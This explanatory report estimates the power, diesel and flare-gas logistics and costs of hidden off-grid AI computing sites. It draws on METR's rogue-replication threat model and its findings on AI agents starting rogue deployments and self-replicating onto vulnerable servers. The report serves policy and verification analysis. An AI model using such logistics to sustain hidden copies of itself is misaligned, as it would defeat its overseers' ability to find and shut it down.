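# Off-grid power for hidden computing from diesel, solar and stranded gas

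## Off-grid power, hidden computing and how much electricity AI hardware uses

An off-grid, or "islanded", site generates all of its own electricity and has no connection to a public network. Remote mines and research stations have long worked this way, usually on diesel. Some AI data centers now do too, mostly because the companies behind them want to avoid the wait for a grid connection. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts that wait at more than five years in some parts of the United States. The broader term "behind-the-meter" covers any generation on the customer's side of the utility meter, whether or not the site also buys from the grid. A supermarket that buys grid power and has solar panels on its roof therefore has behind-the-meter power but is not off-grid.

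Hidden computing is computing whose operator keeps its existence, location or purpose from the authorities. The operator might be a government breaking a treaty, a criminal group, or a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of its developers) with people acting for it. A site can be off-grid without being hidden, such as a data center announced in a press release, or hidden without being off-grid, such as an ordinary office running undeclared AI chips on grid power. A hidden operator has reason to avoid the grid because the utility holds an address and a record of consumption, and can disconnect the line. The operator might try to do without the utility by using diesel generators, gas from oil fields, or solar panels with batteries.

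### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A site that draws one megawatt (MW) for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). At that rate, it uses 24 MWh in a day and 8,760 MWh in a year. An operator has to plan for power and energy separately, because the highest power the site draws determines how large its generators and cables must be, while the energy it uses determines how much fuel it burns.

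The usual unit of AI hardware is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An "H100-equivalent" is the quantity of other hardware that does as much AI computing as one H100. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) recorded a mean peak of 696 watts per H100 in a stress test, and 72.5 watts at idle. Manufacturers sell H100s in groups of eight, in a server (a "node") that also contains ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and fans. Nvidia rates the whole node at 10.2 kilowatts (kW).

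In practice, nodes draw less power than that rating. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier and a language model on one node and measured a maximum draw of about 8.4 kW (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*). Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined those measurements with data from a commercial operator and found that even intensive training averaged no more than 76% of the rating, or about 7.8 kW (*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*).

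A data center uses more electricity than its computing equipment does. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer becomes heat, which fans, pumps and chillers have to carry away. A little electricity is also lost at each step on its way to the chips. In a large gas-powered data center, transformers raise the voltage of the generator's output to cross the site and lower it again at the hall, and then the server's power supply converts it from alternating to direct current. The industry expresses the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity the facility uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and losses add 20%.

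### From chips to megawatts

For most purposes, it is enough to assume that one H100-equivalent needs about 1 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use this figure in *How to Catch a GPU* to match 100 H100-equivalents with 100 kW, 1,000 with 1 MW and 10,000 with 10 MW.

Other published figures look inconsistent with this, sometimes within a single paper. In their 2026 model, Newkirk and colleagues assume that an eight-chip node averages 7.3 kW, or 0.91 kW per chip. Yet they give a site with 100,000 chips a design load of about 131 MW, or 1.31 kW per chip, which is 44% higher.

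A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 nodes, which draw 91 MW on average (7.3 kW each) and 106 MW at their peak (8.5 kW each). To find the largest load the power system must be able to carry, the model multiplies the peak by the PUE that the site exceeds in only 1% of hours, then adds a 5% margin. The result is 131 MW, which implies a PUE of about 1.17.

The 1 kW rule falls between the two and is a fair estimate of the whole site's average draw per chip, because 0.91 kW plus 10% for cooling and losses comes to 1 kW. A site with 1,000 H100s would therefore burn fuel for about 1 MW but need about 1.3 MW of generating capacity, not counting spare generators. A container full of chips in a hot place would probably need somewhat more power.

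This report compares power sources at three reference sites, of 100 kW, 1 MW and 10 MW. Each figure is the whole site's average load over day and night.

| Average load | H100-equivalents | Electricity per day | Copies of a one-terabyte model | Training operations in 30 days | Typical cooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kW | 100 | 2.4 MWh | 6 | about 10^23 | Air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container |
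| 1 MW | 1,000 | 24 MWh | 62 | about 10^24 | Air-cooled chillers |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 240 MWh | 625 | about 10^25 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |

The column on copies covers inference, which means running a trained model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights, or learned numbers, of the leading open models at around one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips, and in practice a copy occupies two nodes. Each copy can answer many requests at once. Smaller models need far less hardware.

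The training column assumes that an H100 achieves 40% of its nominal speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Four proposed international agreements in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The 1 MW site reaches the lowest limit in about a month. One of the four agreements would also monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 draws about 16 kW, far less than the smallest reference site.

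Even so, 10 MW is small by leading companies' standards. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The 10 MW site is therefore at the very bottom of the range for frontier training, although several sites could pool their work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly do a large training run.

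These chip counts will go out of date because newer chips do more computing per watt. If a chip does twice the work for the same electricity, the 1 MW site will hold 2,000 H100-equivalents and its fuel bill will stay the same. Better algorithms also let a site do more with the same power, and their effect may be larger. In the estimates that Barnett collects, the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. That range is too wide to plan with, but even at its low end, within about two years a 1 MW site could do what takes 10 MW today. This is a good reason to define the reference sites by their electrical load, which determines the fuel, panels and deliveries they need, whatever chips they use.

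### Why anyone would hide a power supply

Hidden sites are a problem for any government that wants to limit AI development, because agreements of the kind described above work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips through the supply chain, partly because finding covert data centers may be difficult. That approach can miss chips that have already disappeared. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. At 1 kW each, a million chips would draw about 1,000 MW, as much as a hundred of the 10 MW sites.

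The missing chips may have nothing to do with secret projects, but they mean that such a project can't be ruled out solely for lack of untracked hardware.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents, raised the possibility that the operator of hidden computing might be an AI. In this scenario, AI agents that no one controls obtain money, buy hardware and run more copies of themselves in dispersed clusters that authorities would find very hard to shut down. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the agents would have to earn enough to fund themselves, acquire computing, install and maintain copies, and adapt when someone tries to stop them.

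The argument depends mostly on dispersion. If the agents work as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own hosting and security habits, an investigator who finds one cell learns little about where the next one is. Insurgencies and hacker networks have survived determined campaigns against them in much this way, and the approach does not obviously require superhuman ability.

Researchers at METR disagreed about how large such a population could become, and its electricity needs would depend on its size. A few hundred chips need only a few hundred kilowatts, which a handful of container-sized sites could supply. A million chips would need as much power as a large city, which would take thousands of small improvised supplies. A population could also be hard to eliminate without being dangerous. Barnett points out that some self-replicating systems might spread widely and still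 be far from capable of large-scale harm.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether those models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

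A rogue deployment inside a company runs on the company's machines, and the company pays for the electricity, so the finding is only indirectly relevant to hidden power. It does measure skill at staying hidden. The agents did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, and running a secret physical site would require all three for months. However, the assessment describes models from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the results are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

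### Reasons for doubt

An operator can often get computing without owning chips. In March 2026, attackers stole from METR a key that gave access to AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit, as METR (2026) disclosed that August. AI agents may be able to do something similar. In experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models that need only one or two chips copied themselves onto deliberately vulnerable servers. An intruder on someone else's server doesn't have to buy fuel. Renting is even simpler for anyone with money and a plausible company name.

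However, stolen computing lasts only until the owner notices, and a cloud provider can close a rented account within hours. Several of the proposed agreements would also require providers to check who their customers are, and thorough enforcement would make owning hardware more attractive. A hidden site is therefore mostly a fallback, and demand for one depends on how well governments police the easier options of stealing or renting computing.

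The other difficulty is the physical work. Somebody has to buy and move the chips, install the cooling, repair the generator and take deliveries. AI agents had a poor record at this kind of work in the first half of 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a nonprofit that covers AI risk, describes a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in four attempts. Another organization put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, listed them for sale, and mismanaged the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days.

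Anecdotes like these are weak evidence about the AI agents of 2027, and they don't apply to human operators, who can run a generator. For now, a government or an organized group is more likely than an AI to build a hidden site, perhaps with AI doing some of the planning. An AI that wanted such a site would have to recruit people, and any recruit or supplier might reveal it.

### Four tests for a power source

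Any operator's power source has to pass four tests at the same site. Cost is the price of each megawatt-hour that reaches the equipment, which the operator must weigh against the value of the computing. Logistics covers what has to reach the site and how often, including fuel, spare parts, panels, and installation and repair workers. Some power sources need most of these before the site opens, while others need deliveries every week for as long as it runs.

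Vulnerability covers how the supply could stop, through equipment failure, bad weather or deliberate cutoff, and how long the computers can keep running afterward. Visibility is how easily the supply can be detected from purchase records, heat, noise and traffic. Visibility matters most for the two smaller reference sites, at 1 MW and 100 kW. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones, so at these two sites the power supply could be easier to find than the computers.

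## Diesel generators and the fuel they need

The operators of a hidden site could buy the same diesel equipment that remote mines use. A generator set, which is an engine and an electrical generator mounted as one unit, arrives by truck almost ready to run. Keeping it fueled is harder, because AI hardware can draw close to its full power day and night.

### From the tank to the computers

Diesel flows from a storage tank through filters to the injectors, which spray it into cylinders of compressed air hot enough to ignite it without a spark. The burning gas pushes pistons that turn a crankshaft. The crankshaft drives the alternator, which produces electricity by spinning an electromagnet inside coils of copper wire. A governor adjusts the fuel flow to keep the engine at a constant speed, because the speed determines the frequency of the current. Large sets usually turn at 1,800 revolutions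 per minute for the 60 hertz used in North America and at 1,500 for the 50 hertz used in Europe.

The switchgear, a cabinet of circuit breakers and controls, sits between the alternator and the computers. It connects the generator to the site, disconnects it during a fault, and synchronizes generators that share a load.

Most of the fuel's energy never becomes electricity. Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* (2012) describes a 16-cylinder machine that burns 422 liters an hour to produce 1,600 kW. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kWh, so the fuel supplies roughly 4,220 kW. About 1,740 kW of that reaches the crankshaft. The radiator fan uses 46 kW and the alternator loses some more, leaving 1,600 kW of electricity, or 38% of the fuel's energy. About 1,340 kW leaves as heat through the radiator and the machine's surfaces, and most of the rest leaves in the exhaust at 454 °C.

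### Standby, prime and continuous ratings

Manufacturers rate a generator set's power according to how the buyer intends to use it. Cummins gives this set three ratings: 2,000 kW for standby, 1,825 kW for prime and 1,600 kW for continuous use. The international standard ISO 8528-1 defines such ratings by the hours a set may run each year and the average load it may carry. Dozier's *Understanding Generator Set Ratings* compares the standard with the categories used by Caterpillar, another large manufacturer.

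| Rating | Hours per year | Highest average load | Type of load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency standby | 200 | 70% of the rating | Varying |
| Standby (Caterpillar only) | 500 | 70% | Varying |
| Prime | Unlimited | 70% | Varying |
| Data center (Caterpillar's version) | Unlimited | 100% | Varying |
| Continuous | Unlimited | 100% | Constant |

A hidden site that ran on an emergency standby set would pass the 200-hour limit on its ninth day. For year-round use, the set with a 2,000 kW nameplate can carry an average of only 1,280 kW under the prime rule (70% of 1,825 kW) or 1,600 kW under the continuous rule. Which rule applies depends on how steady the computers' load is. Under either rule, one set is enough for the 1 MW site, which peaks at about 1.3 MW. The 10 MW site would need eight or nine, not counting spares.

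Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* (2024) gives another 2,000 kW standby set a "data center continuous" rating of 1,825 kW, the same as its prime rating, but this higher figure might not hold at an islanded site, which has no grid. The ISO definition leaves the figure to the manufacturer, who may take into account how reliable the local grid is. Most data centers have a good grid connection and seldom need their generators.

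Heat and thin air lower all these numbers. With its standard radiator, the 2012 Cummins set delivers full continuous power only at sea level and at temperatures up to 36 °C. It loses 5.7% of its output for every 305 meters of altitude and 17.5% for every 10 °C above that temperature. At 1,000 meters and 46 °C, it would lose about a third of its output.

A backup generator wears out if it runs all year because its standby setting allows the engine to work harder, though the engine is often no weaker than those in units rated for longer use. On modern engines, the control software mostly determines whether a machine operates as a standby, prime or continuous unit, as Algrain (2014) explains in *A Holistic View On Generator Set Ratings*. Working harder raises the pressures and temperatures in the cylinders, which fatigues the block, heads and pistons and wears down the valves, rings and bearings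 faster.

But manufacturers usually fit standby sets with a smaller alternator. US standards let its windings run 25 °C hotter than in continuous duty, and Algrain says the insulation then ages four to eight times as fast. This does no harm in a machine that runs for less than 500 hours a year, but running one for all 8,760 hours would age the insulation as much as four to eight years of continuous duty.

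These effects come from running near the standby rating. A 2,000 kW standby set carrying only 1,000 kW would stay much cooler and could probably last for years with proper service, although it would burn more fuel per MWh. Backup generators are common, so wear alone would not stop an operator who had a few large ones.

### Service and overhaul

Caterpillar's *Maintenance Intervals* (2010) is the best public guide to maintaining a generator that runs constantly. It is an excerpt from the manual for the 3500B series, which includes sets of roughly the size a 1 MW site would use. Its prime-power schedule includes daily jobs such as checking the oil, coolant and load, and draining water and sediment from the fuel tank. Every 250 hours, or about ten days, someone has to take an oil sample, clean the radiator, and inspect the belts and hoses. The oil needs changing every 250, 500 or 1,000 hours,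 depending on the size of the sump. The fuel filters need attention every 1,000 hours, the turbocharger every 2,000, and the water pump and starting motor every 6,000.

A generator running continuously with an oil change every 500 hours needs 17 or 18 changes a year, or about one every three weeks. The 2012 Cummins set holds 378 liters of oil, so it would use about 6,600 liters a year on that schedule. That is a tiny amount compared with the fuel, but the operator still has to bring in the fresh oil and take the dirty oil away. Caterpillar's *Extended Service Interval (ESI)* option for telecom and remote sites extends the interval on some sets from 500 hours to 1,000, with an oil top-up tank and double fuel filters. Every oil change stops the engine, so a site that cannot tolerate interruptions needs a second generator.

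The larger jobs are overhauls. Caterpillar puts the first "top-end" overhaul at 7,500 hours for engines that run at 1,800 revolutions per minute and about 60% load. Mechanics remove and rework the cylinder heads and replace the fuel injectors. A major overhaul follows at 15,000 or 22,500 hours, depending on the model. Mechanics take the engine apart, replace the main bearings and piston rings, and measure the crankshaft for wear. A generator that runs constantly needs its first overhaul after about ten months and the major one after 20 to 31 months, while a backup set that runs 200 hours a year would take more than 37 years to reach its first. Engines that run more slowly, at 1,500 revolutions per minute, don't need the first overhaul until 9,000 hours.

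Caterpillar considers fuel a better measure of wear than hours, because it reflects how hard the engine has worked. The hours until an overhaul are

H = F ÷ R

where F is the fuel the engine can burn before the overhaul and R is the fuel it burns per hour. For the largest engine in the series, the 3516B, F is 2 million liters for the first overhaul. At 270 liters an hour, which is about right for a 1 MW load, that gives 7,400 hours. At 400 liters an hour, it gives 5,000 hours, or less than seven months.

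An engine doesn't stop when it passes one of these limits, and the company that recommends the overhauls also sells the parts. An operator with a six-month project could start with a new generator and skip overhauls. Over longer periods, neglect would probably cause breakdowns. *3500 Series Cat Maintenance*, a guide to the same engines from the generator reseller US Power Co, lists practices that speed up wear, including exceeding the engine's rating, postponing service, using the wrong fuel or oil, and running in heat or dust. A hidden site that has trouble getting parts and mechanics could easily do several of these at once.

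### How much fuel a site burns

A perfectly efficient generator would need 100 liters of diesel to produce one megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh). Real generators of this size convert 36% to 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity at a good load, so they need about 250 to 280 liters (66 to 74 US gallons) per MWh.

The manufacturers' figures agree with this fairly well. The 2012 Cummins set uses 264 liters per MWh at its full continuous rating. Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* (2019), for a 50-hertz model, gives 363 liters an hour at 1,500 kW, or 242 liters per MWh, which is slightly below the range.

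Generators are less efficient at low load. The 2012 set burns 320 liters per MWh at half load and 373 at a quarter load. At a steady 1 MW, it would burn about 300 liters an hour, while the 50-hertz model would burn about 243, a difference of half a million liters over a year. Generators sized for a 100 kW site are usually somewhat less efficient than either.

A middle figure of 270 liters per MWh gives the following for the three reference sites. A large road tanker carries about 35,000 liters.

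| Average load | Diesel per day | One tanker lasts | Storage for 7 days | Storage for 30 days | Diesel per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kW | 650 liters | 54 days | 4,500 liters | 19,000 liters | 240,000 liters |
| 1 MW | 6,500 liters | 5.4 days | 45,000 liters | 194,000 liters | 2.4 million liters |
| 10 MW | 65,000 liters | 13 hours | 450,000 liters | 1.9 million liters | 24 million liters |

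The 100 kW site needs about seven tankers a year, and a month's reserve fits in a single shipping tank container. The 1 MW site needs a tanker about every five days, and a month's reserve fills about eight of those containers. The 10 MW site needs nearly two tankers a day, and its month's reserve of 56 tanker loads requires a small fuel depot.

Storage protects the site from a missed delivery, but it doesn't reduce the number of deliveries. The operator also has to maintain the tanks and filters, because water and sediment collect in stored diesel. Caterpillar warns that poor maintenance of either wears out fuel injectors.

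### What the fuel cost in 2026

The fuel cost of electricity is

cost per MWh = liters burned per MWh × price per liter

Generating a megawatt-hour takes 270 liters of diesel, or 71.3 US gallons, so each dollar in the price per gallon adds about $71 to the cost.

The average US retail price of diesel rose from $3.50 a gallon on January 12, 2026, to a peak of $6.53 on September 22, then fell to just under $6.00 by November 16 (Geman, 2026, *Average diesel prices are under $6 per gallon for the first time*). At one station in Los Angeles, the price passed $8. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, and the fighting disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. ABC News' *Diesel prices at record highs amid Strait of Hormuz disruption, Russia-Ukraine war* (2026) also links the high prices to Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil facilities.

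The price has since fallen, dropping another 22 cents in the week before December 2 (Hume, 2026, *Diesel prices extend November decline as Strait of Hormuz tensions resurface*). That implies a national average of about $5.80 or a little less.

These roadside pump prices include road tax. The US federal tax on diesel is normally 24.4 cents a gallon, and state taxes bring the usual total to about 60 cents. Fuel for a stationary generator is generally exempt, and suppliers dye it red so that inspectors can spot it in a truck's tank. Without the tax, the December price would be about $5.20.

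| Diesel price | Per gallon | Fuel cost per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US retail, January 12, 2026 (pre-war) | $3.50 | $250 |
| The same, without road tax | $2.90 | $207 |
| US retail, September 22, 2026 (record) | $6.53 | $466 |
| US retail, early December 2026 (estimate) | $5.80 | $414 |
| The same, without road tax | $5.20 | $371 |

A 1 MW site would spend about $3.2 million a year on fuel at the untaxed December price and about $1.8 million at the untaxed January price. An operator who had budgeted on pre-war prices would have seen the cost of electricity nearly double in eight months, and could have cut consumption only by turning off computers.

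The diesel shortage may ease slowly. Gulf Times' *Diesel supplies to remain 'tight' into 2027* (2026) reports an October forecast from the International Energy Agency (IEA) that the market would stay tight "well into 2027". The IEA expected a surplus in the first quarter of 2027 as refineries recover, but not one large enough to make up for the shortage that had built up since February. Cheaper crude oil doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the war also damaged refineries in the Gulf. In late November, Reuters' *Oil's Iran war recovery masks a diesel shortage* (2026) reported that crude was plentiful again but diesel was still scarce.

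Some governments sell diesel for far less than the world market price. Libya, for example, has for years charged only a few US cents a liter. At 3 cents, the fuel for a megawatt-hour would cost about $8, so fuel prices in such a country would hardly limit a hidden site, but fuel supply might. Cheap official fuel often runs short, partly because smugglers divert so much of it, and a buyer who wants 2.4 million liters a year would need a large share of a local depot's supply.

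Smuggled diesel has to sell for less than legal fuel where it is sold, but the smuggler keeps much of the difference. A buyer who got 30% off the December retail price would pay about $290 per MWh, still more than at the average American pump price in January. The fuel's quality is also uncertain, and Caterpillar advises inspecting the injectors more often in engines that run on fuels it does not recommend.

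### The "fully burdened" cost of fuel

These prices apply at a pump or a depot, and a remote site also has to pay for delivery. The US military calculates a "fully burdened" cost of fuel, which is the purchase price plus the cost of delivering it to the machine that burns it, including the tanker trucks and their upkeep, the depots and pipelines, and the soldiers who guard the convoys. Congress required the Pentagon to include this cost when comparing new equipment, because a vehicle that looks cheap to run at the depot price can be very expensive to run at the front.

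The most useful figures come from a Marine Corps team that went to Afghanistan in 2009. CNAS's *On the Cost of DOD Energy in Afghanistan* (2011) reports that the military bought fuel for $2.19 a gallon that August. Delivery raised the cost to $6.39 at a forward operating base and an estimated $11.70 at remote outposts. At 71.3 gallons per MWh, the fuel for each megawatt-hour would cost $456 at the base and $835 at the outposts.

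Some published figures are higher. *Trick question*, a magazine article on the Pentagon's fuel bill, gives $13 a gallon for fuel delivered by ground to a forward location in peacetime and $100 to $600 in hostile areas. The most commonly quoted figure is $400 a gallon, or more than $28,000 per MWh. CNAS, a Washington think tank, objects that the military rarely pays anything like that and that the figure reflects extreme cases, such as an aircraft that has to refuel in flight while carrying fuel to an isolated outpost. The range of $6 to $13 a gallon is a better guide to the cost of delivery by road, even in a war.

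Most of the burden is a cost per gallon moved, so it adds to the fuel's purchase price. In Afghanistan, delivery added $4.20 a gallon at the base and $9.51 at the outposts. With fuel at $5.20 a gallon, the same additions would bring the price to $9.40 and $14.71, or about $670 and $1,050 per MWh, without adjusting for inflation since 2009. Civilian sites can also reach this level. Energy Central, a power industry website, puts the cost of diesel electricity at a remote Alaskan mine at more than $1,000 per MWh, although that figure covers more than fuel.

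For a hidden site beside a paved road in an industrial district, delivery might add only a few cents a gallon, as it does for any other customer. The site would not need armed escorts unless someone was attacking its convoys. It might have to pay for discretion, through middlemen, small loads or drivers it trusts. Nobody publishes prices for that, but on an ordinary road it would probably add much less than the war in Afghanistan did. Delivery to a desert or a mountain would cost closer to the military figures, so an operator who chose a more remote site to avoid attention would pay more for each gallon.

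### Quick to install, hard to sustain

The 2012 Cummins set weighs about 16 metric tons, which one heavy truck can carry. It needs a level base, a tank, cables and switchgear, and a competent crew with the parts at hand can have it running in days or weeks. No other source of a megawatt is as easy to buy and move. But at a 1 MW load, a set of this size burns its own weight in diesel about every three days.

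Diesel therefore suits a project with an end date. A 30-day training run at the 1 MW site would be enough to reach the lowest limit in the proposed international agreements. It would need 194,000 liters of diesel, costing about $270,000 before tax at December's price. The operator could store all of it on site before the run started, so a blockade that began on the first day would not interrupt the run. The engine would need at most two or three oil changes in that time. A run of the same length at 10 MW would take 56 tanker loads of diesel.

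A population of AI agents that meant to keep running indefinitely would be in a much worse position. Over two years, a 1 MW site would need about 135 tankers of fuel, about 35 oil changes and two engine overhauls. Any break in supply that outlasted the fuel in its tanks would shut it down. Splitting the load among ten 100 kW sites, as in the dispersed cells of METR's scenario, would cut each site's deliveries to about one tanker every eight weeks. But the total amount of fuel would not fall, and ten engines would need servicing instead of one, each with daily checks and its own mechanic who knows where it is.

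## Flared and stranded gas as a fuel for computing

Many oil wells produce gas that their owners burn because nobody will buy it. A computing site beside such a well could run on that gas and need almost no fuel tankers. Bitcoin miners have done this since the late 2010s. One of them, Crusoe, went on to build some of the world's largest AI data centers, and its history is the best public evidence of how well waste gas can power AI hardware.

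### Why oil producers burn gas

Crude oil holds dissolved gas under pressure, like soda in a sealed bottle. As the oil rises up the well, the pressure falls and the gas bubbles out. This "associated gas" is mostly methane, mixed with ethane, propane and heavier hydrocarbons. A producer can't pump the oil without also bringing up the gas.

A truck can carry oil from a remote well, but gas at ordinary pressure takes up about a thousand times as much room for the same energy, so in practice it needs a pipeline and usually a processing plant. If these would cost more than the gas would earn, the gas is "stranded". The producer could inject it back underground, as The Examination's *Companies are burning off more gas from oil fields* (2026) points out, but that takes expensive compressors, while flaring (burning the gas off) takes little more than a tall pipe and a flame.

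Gas can be stranded for years or for weeks, so anyone who plans to run computers on it needs to know the cause. Crusoe's *A New Technology For Flare Mitigation*, a presentation to oil producers from about 2021, lists the common ones. Badlands or a stubborn landowner may block a pipeline permanently. In other places the pipeline is full, the processing plant has broken down, or the producer has drilled ahead of a pipeline that will arrive next year.

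The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) values the gas that producers flared in 2025 at $54 billion and estimates that ending routine flaring would cost $70 billion to $100 billion. The investment would pay for itself in about two years if producers could sell the gas at its market value, but most flares burn because the gas can't reach a market.

### From the well to the computers

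The mixture from the well flows into a separator, a steel vessel where the gas rises and the oil and water settle. The gas leaves through a pipe that normally runs to the flare. A computing company fits a manifold and a valve to that pipe to divert some or all of the gas.

At this point the gas is still wet and often dirty. A scrubber slows it so that droplets fall out before they damage the engine. Chilling condenses some of the propane and heavier hydrocarbons, which otherwise tend to ignite too early in the cylinders and force the operator to run the engine below its rating. Hydrogen sulfide also has to come out, because it is poisonous and forms acids that corrode the engine. Small sites usually pass the gas through a chemical that reacts with the sulfide, and somebody has to replace it when it is spent.

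Crusoe would accept gas with less than 20 parts per million of hydrogen sulfide, a pressure of 30 to 150 pounds per square inch, and a heating value of 900 to 2,500 British thermal units (BTU) per cubic foot. Pure methane has about 1,000 BTU per cubic foot and pure propane about 2,500, so the heating-value limits exclude very little. The sulfur limit excludes more, because gas from some Middle Eastern fields contains hundreds of times the permitted amount of hydrogen sulfide and needs a treatment plant to clean it.

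The clean gas then goes to an engine or a turbine. A gas engine works like the diesel engines described earlier, except that a spark plug ignites the fuel. In a turbine, a compressor forces air into a burner, and the hot exhaust spins a bladed wheel. Turbines handle changes in the gas better and need less routine service, but small ones convert only about 25% to 35% of the fuel's energy to electricity, compared with 35% to 42% for a good engine. The electricity passes through switchgear to a modular data center, a container or skid that holds the computers and their cooling.

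Crusoe told producers that it needed one or two days to connect the gas, a day to place the generator, one to five days for the computing module and a day to start up, or four to nine days in total once the equipment had arrived. Delivery took several weeks to several months. The flare stays in place to burn whatever gas the generators don't use.

### How many megawatts a flare can carry

The calculation is

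average power = gas per day × energy content × efficiency ÷ 24 hours

A cubic foot of gas with 1,000 BTU holds 0.293 kWh, so a million cubic feet a day supplies 293 MWh of heat, or an average of 12.2 MW. An engine that converts 35% to 40% of this heat to electricity delivers 4.3 to 4.9 MW, hence the usual rule of 4 to 5 MW per million cubic feet a day.

A 165 MW power station in Iraq's Kurdistan Region can serve as a check. It uses 1.13 million cubic meters (40 million cubic feet) of associated gas a day from the Sarqala oil field, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. If the station runs at full output, it gets 4.1 MW from each million cubic feet a day. The same volume of propane-rich gas, at 1,500 BTU per cubic foot, could produce 6 or 7 MW if the engine can run on it.

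At a middle figure of 4.5 MW, the reference sites need the following.

| Average load | Gas per day | Gas per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kW | 22,000 cubic feet | 0.23 million cubic meters |
| 1 MW | 220,000 cubic feet | 2.3 million cubic meters |
| 10 MW | 2.2 million cubic feet | 23 million cubic meters |

These figures are averages, but the gas flow must also cover the site's peak demand. The 1 MW site peaks at about 1.3 MW, which requires gas at a rate of 290,000 cubic feet a day. Crusoe's minimum was 300,000, so the 1 MW site is about the smallest project the company would consider. A 100 kW site would need an operator willing to take on smaller projects than Crusoe would.

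Gas is much harder to store than diesel. A week of fuel for the 1 MW site takes up 45 cubic meters as diesel, but 44,000 cubic meters as gas at ordinary pressure. Compressing the gas reduces its volume but requires extra machinery and high-pressure tanks. In practice, a flare-gas site without another fuel shuts down soon after its gas supply stops.

Interruptions to the gas supply may be infrequent. Crusoe's co-founder Cully Cavness said that gas was available 98% to 99% of the time where the company worked (Brigham, 2024, *How a natural gas-powered Bitcoin miner became a darling of climate tech*). The remaining 1% to 2% is 88 to 175 hours a year. A diesel generator could cover those hours at the 1 MW site with 24,000 to 47,000 liters of fuel. That is about one tanker a year, compared with nearly 70 if the site ran only on diesel.

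### Crusoe's flare-gas business

Cavness, who had worked in oil and gas, and Chase Lochmiller, who had studied AI, founded Crusoe in 2018. The company bought gas at a "delivery point" on the well site and handled everything beyond it. The oil producer paid little or nothing and could keep pumping without breaking flaring rules. *Bitcoin miners help US oil producers cut flaring* (Cunningham, 2021) reported that North Dakota, for example, allowed producers to flare at most 9% of their gas in 2021, and that they were exceeding the limit that July.

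By October 2021, Crusoe had 44 modular data centers in four states. It expected to have 60 and to use almost 10 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for 40 to 50 MW. Later, a contract with XCL Resources in Utah's Uinta Basin added 6 million cubic feet a day, enough for 24 to 30 MW. When ESG Review reported that contract, Crusoe had just over 120 modules, which had consumed 4 billion cubic feet of gas in 2022, or about 11 million a day. That is enough for an average of about 50 MW.

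In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) reported more than 425 modules with over 250 MW of capacity, in seven US states and Argentina. The average module was about 600 kW, so two would make up the 1 MW reference site. Crusoe told Brigham in 2024 that it had about 30 sites. Dividing the 2025 capacity by that number gives about 8 MW per site, close to the 10 MW reference site. The capacity total may include modules that Crusoe had already retired, so the true average per site could be lower.

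The same announcement said that NYDIG, a Bitcoin and power company, would buy both the mining operation and the flare business. About 135 employees would move to NYDIG, along with generating equipment that Data Center Dynamics put at more than 270 MW. This ratio of roughly one employee for every 2 MW suggests that a fleet of these sites needs few people. A lone hidden site would need more people per megawatt, because it could not share mechanics among many wells as Crusoe could.

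### How much AI ran on flare gas

AI almost certainly made up a small share of the computing at Crusoe's oil-field sites, although the company has not published a figure that separates it from Bitcoin mining. Crusoe said it began with mining and later ran AI on clusters of graphics processors. Cunningham mentioned AI as a use of the system in 2021. But Brigham found that nearly all of Crusoe's revenue had come from cryptocurrency, and that AI overtook it only in about April 2024.

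Even then, much of the AI work was probably done elsewhere. Data Center Dynamics reports that Crusoe's AI cloud took space in colocation data centers, which rent room to many companies, before Crusoe built its own permanent facilities. One of the rented sites was in Iceland, which runs on hydropower and geothermal energy. Crusoe would not tell Brigham how much of its computing ran on gas.

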